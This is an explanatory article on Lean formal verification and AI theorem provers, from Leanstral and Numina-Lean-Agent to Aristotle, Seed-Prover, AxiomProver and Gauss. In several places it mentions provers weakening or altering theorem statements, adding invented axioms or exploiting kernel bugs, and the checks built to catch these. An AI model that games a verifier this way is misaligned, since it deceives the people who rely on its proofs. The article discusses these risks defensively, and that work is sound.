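A theorem about a program does not cover faults in the system that runs it. The lean-zip experiment tested for such faults in spring 2026. Claude received the code without its theorems and documentation, because a model that knew the code was verified might have stopped looking early. It used sixteen fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of altered inputs to cause a crash. They executed the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

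The more serious of the two faults was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to allocate memory, among other things. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, the result was

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

so the runtime reserved 23 bytes for an array that was supposed to be astronomically large. Data read into the array could then overwrite whatever came after it in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a classic security hole. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

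The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader. A small archive could list a false, enormous size for a file inside it, and the reader would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the program.

Neither fault contradicts a theorem, and the Lean decompression function still reverses the compression function. But because of the overflow, proving this doesn't show that the program is secure. The same is true of every Lean program that allocates byte arrays, however good its proofs are. The crash only calls into question the description of lean-zip as a verified program, since the proofs covered compression and decompression but not the reading of archives.

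The fuzzers found no memory faults in the compiled application code, but the theorems may not be the main reason. Claude attributed the result to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion, which exclude many such faults before anyone states a theorem. The round-trip theorem rules out a different error, decompression returning the wrong data, which a fuzzer that looks for crashes would be unlikely to detect.

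By October the Lean team wanted to verify parts of the compiler too, but hadn't yet done so. Proofs about programs in other languages require trusting one more step. Aeneas, for instance, translates Rust code into Lean, and the proof is about the translated code.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, proposed four questions for anyone who is told that Lean has checked a result, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

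1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

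Matching the statements can take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. This reasoning works because mathematicians already believed the classification, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. It doesn't work for a new program, because an easy proof may just mean that the specification was weak.

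Compiling a large proof can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files while it compiles.

Comparator can answer most of questions 3 and 4 automatically. Question 1 needs judgement, and most of the errors may be there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of that AI-written website. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but after repairs all the kernels accepted every file. However, thirteen sentences on the site went beyond what the files proved. This was a small site's check of its own pages, so the numbers don't generalize, but the pattern resembles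 what Buzzard found in OpenAI's papers.

### People specify, machines prove

In its March announcement, Mistral called Lean a "perfect verifier" when discussing running several attempts in parallel. That description is nearly accurate for this purpose, since the kernel can pick out a valid proof among the failures. A rejection doesn't mean much, though, because the proof may be wrong even if the program is correct.

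The phrase goes too far as a description of the software development that Mistral hopes for, because Lean can't check whether the formal specification matches what the person wanted. Someone has to write that specification, and if an AI does it, people have to trust the AI's specification instead of its code.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this translation can't be automated reliably. It shows that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. It also finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanied. The Lean theorem is still proved, but that doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Likewise, a proof about a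 program doesn't show that the comments and documentation an AI wrote alongside it are accurate.

The general result is less discouraging for software than it sounds because it covers every possible text. A programmer only has to settle the meaning of particular requirements, and can explain what they meant if asked.

Reviewing a specification instead of code can take less work, because a specification can be much shorter. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the final statement of Anthropic's Fermat proof, which takes up four lines and uses only familiar operations on natural numbers. A reader can check those lines without reading the other 13 million. If someone replaces `maximum` with a faster function, the new function needs its own proof, but the two conditions stay the same and don't need another review.

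This reply is strong for sorting, compression and data structures, where the requirement is short and the code can be long and intricate. It is weaker where the specification needs thousands of lines of new definitions. For much of an ordinary application, such as its user interface, nobody has a short formal statement of what counts as correct.

Reviewers can at least test a specification before they rely on it. In Karazoupis's example, evaluating the faulty Goldbach statement at 20 exposed the mistake, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Reviewers can also check whether the specification accepts an obviously wrong program, such as n + k for the maximum.

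## Open models, open harnesses and the claim to be first

Mistral AI called Leanstral "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4", a description that does not mention proving code. Just before it, the company described its hope for coding agents that prove their own implementations correct and called the release a first major step in that direction. Readers who combine the two statements may take Mistral to be making a larger claim, that Leanstral was the first open-source code agent to prove its output.

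Mistral's March material doesn't support the larger claim. Provers had been producing machine-checked proofs for years, and in 2025 the VERINA benchmark already tested whether models could prove that programs met their specifications. Leanstral repaired a definition in one of Mistral's two examples and proved facts about programs from a university course in the other. It didn't write a new program and then prove it correct in either example.

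Mistral also makes a narrower claim to be first. Its documentation lists Leanstral as "Our first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4", which compares it only with Mistral's other products.

The announcement's version of the claim is the one worth testing. Whether it is true depends on what counts as an agent and which parts of it must be open. Mistral contrasted Leanstral with "wrappers around large generalist models" and with systems that focus on single mathematical problems. Both kinds of system existed before March 2026, and some were open in some way.

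### Models that write a whole proof

A whole-proof model writes a complete proof of a given formal statement. Lean checks the proof, and if it fails, the user asks for another. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) presents this method as a response to the inefficiency of earlier provers, which predicted one tactic at a time and searched through the many possible continuations.

Several laboratories published the weights of such models in 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out in April. Its training relied on splitting a proof into smaller claims, as in this made-up example:

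```lean
theorem product_is_24 (a b : Nat)
    (h₁ : a + b = 10) (h₂ : a = b + 2) :
    a * b = 24 := by
  have hb : b = 4 := by sorry
  have ha : a = 6 := by sorry
  simp [ha, hb]
```

The outline contains two intermediate claims, that b is 4 and that a is 6, and its last line derives the theorem from them. Each `sorry` is a separate, easier problem (here `omega` solves both). DeepSeek had a large general model write such outlines and a much smaller prover fill the gaps. It then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the completed proofs, together with the large model's reasoning in ordinary language, and followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs Lean accepted.

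Kimina-Prover appeared in the same month, from Project Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It learned to mix informal reasoning with fragments of Lean before giving its final proof. Goedel-Prover-V2, which a team led from Princeton described in August, can also revise a failed proof after reading the compiler's errors. (A relative, Goedel-Code-Prover, later applied similar methods to proofs about programs.)

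A model that revises its proof after errors already does a small part of what an agent does, but its task is still to prove a single given statement. In a real Lean project, that statement may depend on definitions in several other files, and the missing step may be a general lemma that belongs in yet another file. Someone has to find the definitions, decide where the lemma should go and make sure the change doesn't break other proofs. A whole-proof model can help only if a person or other software first splits the project into isolated problems.

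None of these models is a code agent, so they don't contradict Mistral's claim. But open-weight models for proving theorems in Lean were no longer new by March 2026.

### Numina-Lean-Agent

Numina-Lean-Agent challenges Mistral's claim to be first much more directly. Project Numina released it in January 2026, two months before Leanstral. It is an agent built for Lean 4, and its code is public.

The project had helped train Kimina-Prover the year before, but this time its researchers did not train a model. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 and connected it to a collection of tools through MCP. Liu and colleagues argue that replacing the model with a better one can improve such a system, and that the system can handle both the proof and the varied work around it.

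One component is lean-lsp-mcp, an add-on that Mistral later trained Leanstral to use. Project Numina also added its own search tool, LeanDex, which takes plain-language questions and looks through several Lean libraries, including Mathlib and the Fermat's Last Theorem project.

Two more tools use other language models. The discussion partner lets Claude query another model for ideas when a proof attempt stalls or when it must choose between strategies. The informal prover writes a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language, which Claude can turn into Lean. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as both a generator, which writes the proof, and a verifier, which checks it for mistakes. The generator revises the proof until the verifier accepts it or twenty rounds have passed.

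Since no kernel can check an informal proof, the verifier examines each one three times and accepts it only if all three verdicts are positive. If a single check let a flawed proof through with probability q, and the checks were independent, the chance of passing all three would be

$$q^3, \quad \text{for example } 0.2^3 = 0.008.$$

The checks can't be fully independent, because the same model makes all of them and may miss the same mistake each time. The rule also rejects more good proofs. If the checks were independent, a verifier that recognizes a correct proof 90% of the time would accept it three times in a row about 73% of the time. An error that gets through wastes effort but can't produce a false theorem, because Lean still checks the final result.

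### Twelve Putnam problems

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, with two sessions of six problems each, labelled A1 to A6 and B1 to B6. The 2025 competition took place in December, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, so the model couldn't have learned the problems in training. Liu and colleagues also turned off internet search. They used formal statements from the team behind another prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, and ran every step one at a time.

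Numina-Lean-Agent proved all twelve. AxiomProver, a closed system, had done the same, and Liu and colleagues put Harmonic's closed prover Aristotle at ten.

The tools made a large difference:

| Configuration | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Without the informal prover | 4 (A1, A2, A4, B3) |
| With the informal prover | 11 (all but A5) |
| With a subagent for A5 | 12 |

Seven of the twelve proofs therefore depended on Gemini's mathematics as well as Claude's Lean.

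Revision also seems to help. On B4, Liu and colleagues compared an informal prover that revised its earlier solution with one that wrote a new solution each time, using the same number of calls. The revising prover led to a complete formal proof after five rounds, while the other had not succeeded after ten. This is one comparison on one problem, but it agrees with the gains Yao found from longer exchanges with the compiler.

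A5 is about patterns of rises and falls. Suppose someone writes the numbers 1 to 4 in some order and notes whether each step goes up or down. Only one order goes up three times. Three orders go up, up, down, and five go up, down, up: 1324, 1423, 2314, 2413 and 3412. The hard part of A5 is proving that alternating patterns like the last one have the most orders, however many numbers there are.

The agent repeatedly got stuck on this lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the conversation had become too long, because Claude followed instructions less well as its context filled up. They gave the lemma to a subagent with a separate context. The subagent asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for an informal hint, tried to formalize it and repeated the process until Lean accepted the lemma.

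The whole problem took Numina-Lean-Agent 34 hours, more than half of the roughly 65 hours it spent on all twelve, and its proof ran to 3,263 lines. AxiomProver took less than nine hours and wrote a proof of 1,878 lines. Numina-Lean-Agent's proofs were shorter on most of the other problems. Its proof of B1 was 328 lines long, compared with AxiomProver's 1,179.

The standard budget was about $50 per problem, but the researchers allowed about $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, for a total of roughly $1,800. They describe these amounts as a guide to relative effort, not exact accounts. The developers thus reached twelve out of twelve by adjusting the system as they went along, with extra spending on two problems and a new method for the one it had failed to solve. This doesn't make the proofs less valid, and Project Numina published all of them for anyone to check. But the score doesn't measure how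 often the standard configuration would solve a new problem.

### Formalizing Brascamp–Lieb with two experts

Besides competition problems, which come with a finished statement, Liu and colleagues tried the agent on a research paper, which is closer to the work Mistral had in mind for Leanstral. One of them, a mathematician, had co-written the paper, a November 2025 preprint on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. These inequalities limit an object's size based on the sizes of its projections. In a well-known special case, the square of a solid's volume is at most the product of the areas of its three shadows along the axes. A box measuring 2 by 3 by 4 has volume 24 and shadows of area 6, 8 and 12, and both 24² and 6 × 8 × 12 equal 576.

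The mathematician and a Lean expert worked with the agent on and off for less than two weeks. When Claude tried to prove the final statement directly, it often chose an awkward formulation and reached a dead end. The team therefore used a blueprint, a document that lists the definitions, intermediate lemmas and final theorem, and records which results each lemma depends on. A model that is good at mathematics plans the steps, and Claude turns them into Lean.

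When a failed proof showed that a lemma lacked an assumption or that a step was too large, the agent revised the blueprint and continued. The humans could also edit the blueprint or leave hints. The result was more than 8,000 lines of Lean, including about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems that the agent had introduced on its own.

In one case it corrected a false lemma about the degenerate case of a space with dimension zero. Every linear map on such a space has norm zero, so the upper bound in the lemma included the factor

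$$0^{\beta/2},$$

where β is a parameter of the theorem. The factor is 0 if β is positive and 1 if β is 0. With a positive β the whole upper bound would be zero, and the inequality would fail. The agent added the assumption β = 0 and left a comment explaining why.

Liu and colleagues regard this ability to repair a statement as new among provers, which could usually only try to prove a doubtful statement and its negation in parallel. It is useful in research, where first versions of lemmas are often slightly wrong. But SafeVerify is designed to catch such changes, because an agent that may repair a statement may also weaken it. In this case, two experts were following the work and the lemma was an intermediate step. An agent working alone would need a rule about which statements it may change.

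This project provides weaker evidence than the Putnam. The human experts were still simplifying the code when the paper came out, and the paper prints only the main theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Readers can't tell from the paper how much of the progress came from the experts.

The agent also had trouble with details that mathematicians hardly notice. It failed completely on one proof because of a conversion between real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, which are different types in Lean, and succeeded only after the team handled such conversions in advance. It usually filled small gaps in a well-organized proof with good code, but its proofs of whole lemmas tended to be long and low-level, and experienced Mathlib contributors often find such proofs too focused on getting a result.

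### How open the agent was

Project Numina open-sourced the part of its system that adapts a coding agent to Lean. The agent loop runs in Claude Code, which Willison, in *mistralai/mistral-vibe*, describes as closed source. The models it uses, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, are also closed. Liu and colleagues criticize closed provers because other researchers can't easily reproduce or extend them. Their own system is much easier to extend, but repeating the Putnam run depends on three companies continuing to offer the same models.

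In principle, a user could replace the closed parts. Mistral AI (2025) released Vibe, an open-source terminal agent, on 9 December 2025, together with Devstral 2, a family of open-weight models for programming. Willison also mentions OpenHands and Kimi CLI as alternatives to Vibe. Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp had been available since March 2025. A user could therefore have put together an open code agent for Lean months before Leanstral, though perhaps not a very good one, because Devstral was a model for general software engineering.

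Mistral's claim to be first therefore depends mostly on the phrase "designed for Lean 4." If the phrase refers to the software around the model, Numina-Lean-Agent came first, provided that an open extension of a closed program counts as open-source. If it refers to the model, Numina-Lean-Agent doesn't qualify, because it uses Opus 4.5, which Anthropic designed for general use.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover

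Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released a rival with open weights in the same month as Leanstral. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as Leanstral.

The model can translate an informal problem into a Lean statement, write a sketch that divides a proof into lemmas, or write the proof itself, either in one piece or using helper lemmas. In all three tasks, it can call Lean tools, read the results and try again.

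The *LongCat-Flash-Prover* model card gives the example of a father who divides ten identical balls among six sons, with at least one for each, which can be done in 126 ways. The model first writes a Lean statement of the problem and sends it to a tool that checks the syntax. A second tool compares the statement with the original text. This comparison is necessary because a statement that omitted the condition "at least one for each" would also compile, but its correct answer would be 3,003.

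Meituan trained the model with these tools through reinforcement learning. The update rule, HisPO, uses ratios of token probabilities, as CISPO does, but when a ratio is too far off, it leaves out the token or even the whole sequence instead of limiting the weight. It also allows for slight differences that may arise between the probabilities calculated by the text-generation software and those calculated by the training software. During training, Meituan also checks for proofs that change the theorem's conditions or add an invented axiom.

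Whole-proof models and agents overlap more than Mistral's contrast suggests. LongCat-Flash-Prover uses tools over several turns, which makes it an agent in a broad sense. But it starts from one problem or one formal statement, and its tools check the text it submits. Meituan doesn't present it as a model for navigating a repository and editing its files.

The two releases were close together. The preprint number of Meituan's paper suggests that it was submitted in the second half of March, probably some days after Leanstral's release. Meituan's model card doesn't give a release date for the weights. If they were online before 16 March, Leanstral was not the first open-weight model trained to use Lean tools, though Mistral trained it for different work.

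### What Leanstral was first to do

| Release | Date | Open parts | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover | April 2025 | weights | one formal statement |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 (paper) | weights | one formal statement |
| Vibe with Devstral 2 | 9 December 2025 | weights and harness | a general software project |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | January 2026 | Lean tools and solutions | a formal statement or a Lean project |
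| Leanstral with Vibe | 16 March 2026 | weights and harness | a Lean project |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | March 2026 | weights | one problem or formal statement |

The claim is strongest in a narrower form, that Leanstral was the first open-weight model whose developer had trained it to work as an agent in real Lean repositories. This is plausible but not certain. Nothing earlier in the table fits that description, but a university group could easily have put a small Lean agent online without attracting much attention.

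"Open-weight" is also more accurate here than "open-source". The March release included the weights and ran in a harness with public code, but Mistral didn't publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could have trained the same model.

Mistral's claim to be first is too broad if it covers Lean agents in general. Numina-Lean-Agent had already shown that a coding agent with public Lean tools could solve hard problems and contribute to a long formalization. Leanstral's advantage over it was that users could also download the model. This matters to anyone who can't send code to an outside company or who needs the same model to be available next year, but it doesn't make Leanstral the better prover.

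Leanstral 1.5 continued the line of open-weight repository agents in the summer, while other developers kept building harnesses around general models. math-ai-org's *MathCode*, from April 2026, is a terminal agent with a public repository. It translates problems into Lean and tries to prove them, by default through OpenAI's Codex program. It keeps Lean running in the background, which cuts the time per check from about 30 seconds to 0.4. It can also store assumptions from a conversation as Lean declarations for later use.

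By October the harnesses had become more elaborate. Zhou (2026) observes in *Maestro* that a proof attempt can fail because the prover needs a hint, because the lemma is false, or because the plan that produced the lemma is wrong. A system that registers only the failure may keep splitting the lemma into smaller pieces until the money runs out. In Maestro, each prover reports why it failed, and a coordinator with a view of the whole proof decides whether to give a hint, correct the lemma or discard that part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems, while the same model in Claude Code proved 19.

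## How the closed provers from other laboratories work

Most of the strongest provers in early 2026 were closed. Their developers did not release the weights, and outsiders could use the systems only as a service, if at all. Harmonic and ByteDance described their methods in detail, but Axiom and Math, Inc. mainly released finished proofs, and much about how their systems search is therefore unknown.

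### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first of these provers. In 2024, it and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students.

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A model trained by reinforcement learning suggests tactics for the current goal, Lean applies them, and a tree search selects which resulting goal to explore next. Lean catches a bad step immediately, but the system has to run Lean at every step. According to ByteDance's researchers, AlphaProof used about 500 TPU-days per PutnamBench problem (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and scored 56%.

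*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main Lean agents and mentions a public programming interface (API) only for Aristotle. An outside mathematician had no obvious way to run AlphaProof in March 2026. By December, AlphaProof's results were mostly of historical interest because newer provers had reached gold-medal level and scored much higher on PutnamBench.

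### Aristotle

Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, also uses tree search. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), the system has three parts: a search for Lean proofs, an informal reasoner that proposes lemmas, and a geometry solver.

The search starts from Lean code with gaps. At each goal, a language model suggests actions, each made up of one or more tactics. An action can leave several new goals, as `split` did in the proof about `maximum`. Aristotle needs only one successful action to prove a goal, but it must prove every new goal that action leaves.

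To choose an action, Aristotle uses a variant of a rule from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. In its standard form, the rule picks the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where Q(a) is the estimated value of the action, P(a) is how strongly the model favours it, N is the number of times the search has visited the goal, n(a) is the number of times it has tried this action, and c is a constant. In Aristotle, P(a) is the action's share of the model's suggestions.

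Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a goal 100 times. One tactic has a value of 0.6, a 0.5 share of the suggestions and 80 tries, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.66. Another has a value of 0.4, a 0.2 share and four tries, so its score is 0.4 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.8. The search tries the second tactic next. If that tactic keeps failing, its score falls and the search tries the first one again.

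When an action leaves several goals, Aristotle starts with the one that looks hardest, because a single unprovable goal makes work on the others pointless. It can also try to prove a goal's negation, which keeps it from using its whole search budget on a false statement. Different tactics often lead to the same goal, so the search merges duplicates.

For harder theorems, the second part first writes an informal proof and breaks it into short lemmas. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. The search tries to prove the lemmas before the main theorem. If it fails, the reasoner receives the list with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, keeps the proved ones and proposes others. Harmonic can also retrain the model on its search attempts at a problem before trying again, a technique called test-time training.

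An informal proof can be useful even if it contains an error. For one IMO problem, Aristotle's draft treated a sequence that decreases at one step as one that keeps decreasing. (The sequence 9, 7, 8 decreases at the first step but then increases.) While formalizing the argument, Aristotle kept the main idea and fixed the error.

The geometry solver, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It combines deduction rules with algebra, turning geometric facts into equations where possible. For example, the lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when

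$$AC^2 + BD^2 = AD^2 + BC^2.$$

Harmonic released Yuclid under the Apache 2.0 licence, so one part of this closed system is open.

At the 2025 IMO, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Yuclid solved the geometry problem, and the Lean search solved the other four. Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, and Aristotle formalized its own lemmas. The run used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel attempts and test-time training, so the result is weak evidence of how Aristotle would perform on an ordinary request.

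Outside competitions, Aristotle also proved several theorems missing from Mathlib. When Harmonic gave it chapters from Terence Tao's Lean textbook on analysis, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

In January 2026, Harmonic opened Aristotle to anyone who signed up. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Sharpe (2026) found it faster than working by hand for filling simple gaps, but thought the proofs could be shorter, as one took five lines where two were enough. Other users waited hours for an unfinished file or reached the limit on computation for a single request. These are anecdotes from the service's first weeks, and Harmonic's engineers were fixing faults as people reported them.

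By March, users could submit incomplete Lean files, problems in plain English or entire papers, according to a developer guide from Eco. The command-line tool also accepted a whole Lean project with an instruction to fill every `sorry`.

Aristotle has since become a product for checking software and hardware. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reported that Harmonic extended it in October 2026 to C programs and chip designs written in Verilog, with usage-based pricing. Companies can also arrange to run it on their own premises, according to Harmonic's *Aristotle* product page. Under the October terms (Harmonic, 2026), customers buy credits in advance and own the output, but may not use it to train a competing model. Harmonic may train on their submissions unless they opt out.

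### Seed-Prover 1.5

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with the first version of Seed-Prover. That system wrote whole proofs and revised them after errors. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that whole-proof models call Lean too rarely and tactic-by-tactic systems call it too often. Their new model usually submits one lemma at a time to Lean.

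This builds on what *Seed-Prover* (2025), the paper on the first version, calls lemma-style proving. The made-up theorem about two numbers from the discussion of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would look like this:

```lean
theorem b_is_4 (a b : Nat)
    (h₁ : a + b = 10) (h₂ : a = b + 2) : b = 4 := by
  omega

theorem a_is_6 (a b : Nat)
    (h₁ : a + b = 10) (h₂ : a = b + 2) : a = 6 := by
  omega

theorem product_is_24 (a b : Nat)
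    (h₁ : a + b = 10) (h₂ : a = b + 2) : a * b = 24 := by
  simp [a_is_6 a b h₁ h₂, b_is_4 a b h₁ h₂]
```

The intermediate claims are now separate theorems. Once Lean accepts `b_is_4`, the system stores it, and the model never has to write that proof again. It can also combine lemmas from different attempts, including failed ones.

Besides Lean, the model can use a Mathlib search tool and run Python programs, for instance to test a conjecture on small numbers. Each attempt is limited to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens. ByteDance first trained the model on examples of tool use, then continued with reinforcement learning, where a complete proof earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned −1. The researchers left out theorems that the model already proved easily or could not prove at all.

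During training, the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the length of an attempt from about 28,000 to 17,000 tokens, while the success rate on the training problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90%. The model searched Mathlib once or twice per attempt on Putnam problems, compared with about ten times on a set of graduate-level algebra problems. Chen and colleagues describe this as learning to use tools because nobody told the model when to search.

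For difficult theorems, this prover works with two other agents. One, the informal prover, writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns that proof into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas. ByteDance trained the sketching model to produce at least three lemmas per sketch, and a sketch counted as a failure if the informal prover judged any of its lemmas false.

The Lean prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model has to revise the outline. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as too hard, writes a new informal proof of it, and splits it further.

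Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. It missed A5, the problem about rises and falls for which Numina-Lean-Agent needed a subagent. The budget was up to 40 H20-days per problem, meaning the work of one Nvidia H20 chip for 40 days. To use all of that in nine hours, ByteDance would have needed

$$\frac{40 \times 24}{9} \approx 107$$

chips for one problem. Many problems took less time, A2 and B3 only half an hour each.

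The paper gives a model identifier, Doubao-Seedprover-1.5, but no price or conditions of use, so it is unclear whether outsiders could run the prover in March 2026. According to the paper, the systems were still some distance from helping with important open problems, and the 15 problems posed by Paul Erdős that they had solved were relatively simple. Other systems have since gone further. AxiomProver, for example, proved an open research conjecture in February 2026.

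### AxiomProver

The company Axiom tested AxiomProver on the same Putnam competition, under conditions closer to those of the contestants. A proctor sent the problems as each session began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the system solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the next few days.

AxiomProver's solution to Problem A4 shows that it could do more than fill in routine steps. The problem is to find the smallest matrix size for which 2,025 matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its neighbours and no others. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.) Axiom's mathematicians tried algebra and found constructions for only up to ten matrices. AxiomProver used matrices that project space onto a line. Two such projections onto different lines commute exactly when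 the lines are perpendicular, so the task becomes finding 2,025 directions in three-dimensional space where only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof checks that the chosen directions have this property.

How AxiomProver arrived at such ideas is unknown. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's page for the published solutions, describes it as a "multi-agent ensemble", which suggests that several agents or models work together. The page reports that the first problem took 110 minutes and seven million tokens, and that the proof contained 23 theorems. In January Axiom had not yet published its promised technical report, and the release included no way for outsiders to use the prover.

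In February, AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem about numerical semigroups. One example of a numerical semigroup is the set of amounts payable with coins worth 3 and 5. The conjecture concerns relations such as five 3-coins being worth the same as three 5-coins, and relations among those relations. Harvey (2026) reported in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* that the system received a description in ordinary language, a one-line instruction to state and prove the conjecture in Lean, and a detail about the proof-checking software. Because AxiomProver wrote the formal statement as well as the proof, people still had to check that the statement matched the conjecture.

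By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on Axiom's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Human mathematicians wrote the papers. Axiom's later proof of the classification of finite simple groups was a far larger project.

### Aleph

Logical Intelligence built Aleph to verify code and fine-tuned it for proofs about programs. But its best-known result by March 2026 was in mathematics, where it solved 637 of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

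Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* explains only part of the method. Aleph divides a proof into lemmas and checks its work with Lean very often. In a second run on problems it had failed before, plus some new ones, the successful proofs needed 4,241 calls to Lean on average, and one needed 27,161. The company counts each of these proofs as a single attempt. This fairly describes what a user sees, but such an attempt has little in common with one try by a whole-proof model.

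For the second run, Logical Intelligence raised the spending limit and had Aleph favour "more expensive models". Aleph therefore appears to be a harness that can use several models, at least one of them fine-tuned, though the company does not name them.

Aleph also had the original English problems, which let it find 15 mistakes in the benchmark's formal statements. Staff checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 15. Numina-Lean-Agent showed the same ability, which is both useful and risky, when it changed a false lemma.

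In December 2025 the company wrote that Aleph was not yet publicly available. By a year later, Harmonic was selling Aristotle for code verification, so Aleph was no longer almost the only prover for that purpose, whether or not it had been released.

### Gauss

Math, Inc. built Gauss for autoformalization, the translation of existing mathematics into Lean. Math, Inc. says that in 2025 Gauss wrote most of a 25,000-line proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. Human experts planned parts of the argument and reviewed important lemmas.

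The next project, on the sphere-packing problem, was much larger. The problem is to find the largest fraction of a space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. Maryna Viazovska solved it for dimension 8 in 2016, which earned her a Fields Medal, and then for dimension 24 with four colleagues. In dimension 8, the best arrangement fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Cohn and Elkies. Take a sufficiently smooth function f, not zero everywhere, that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform is never negative. Then no packing in d dimensions can be denser than

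$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)} \cdot \text{Vol}\left(B_d\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right),$$

where the hat marks the Fourier transform and the last factor is the volume of a ball of radius ½. In dimension 8 that volume is π⁴/6144. A function for which the first factor is 16 therefore gives a limit of exactly π⁴/384, and Viazovska found one.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of the proof existed in Lean before Gauss completed it. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska had started the project in March 2024. With other contributors, they had written a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. One missing part was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one of the two pieces of Viazovska's function unchanged and reverses the sign of the other.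 This required moving the path of an integral in a way that Mathlib didn't support.

In five days, Gauss supplied this and everything else that was missing, which brought the project to about 80,000 lines. A cleanup reduced it to 60,000. The human team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

Dimension 24 had no such blueprint. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* that Gauss received only the original paper and turned it into around 120,000 lines of Lean. This took two weeks and brought the total for both dimensions to about 200,000 lines. The dimension 24 proof is better evidence of what Gauss could do alone, because in dimension 8 people had already chosen the definitions and divided up the proof.

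The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers' own history, describes how they checked the dimension 8 code. They confirmed that Gauss had not changed any definitions, looked for extra axioms and metaprogramming tricks, and ran `lean4checker`.

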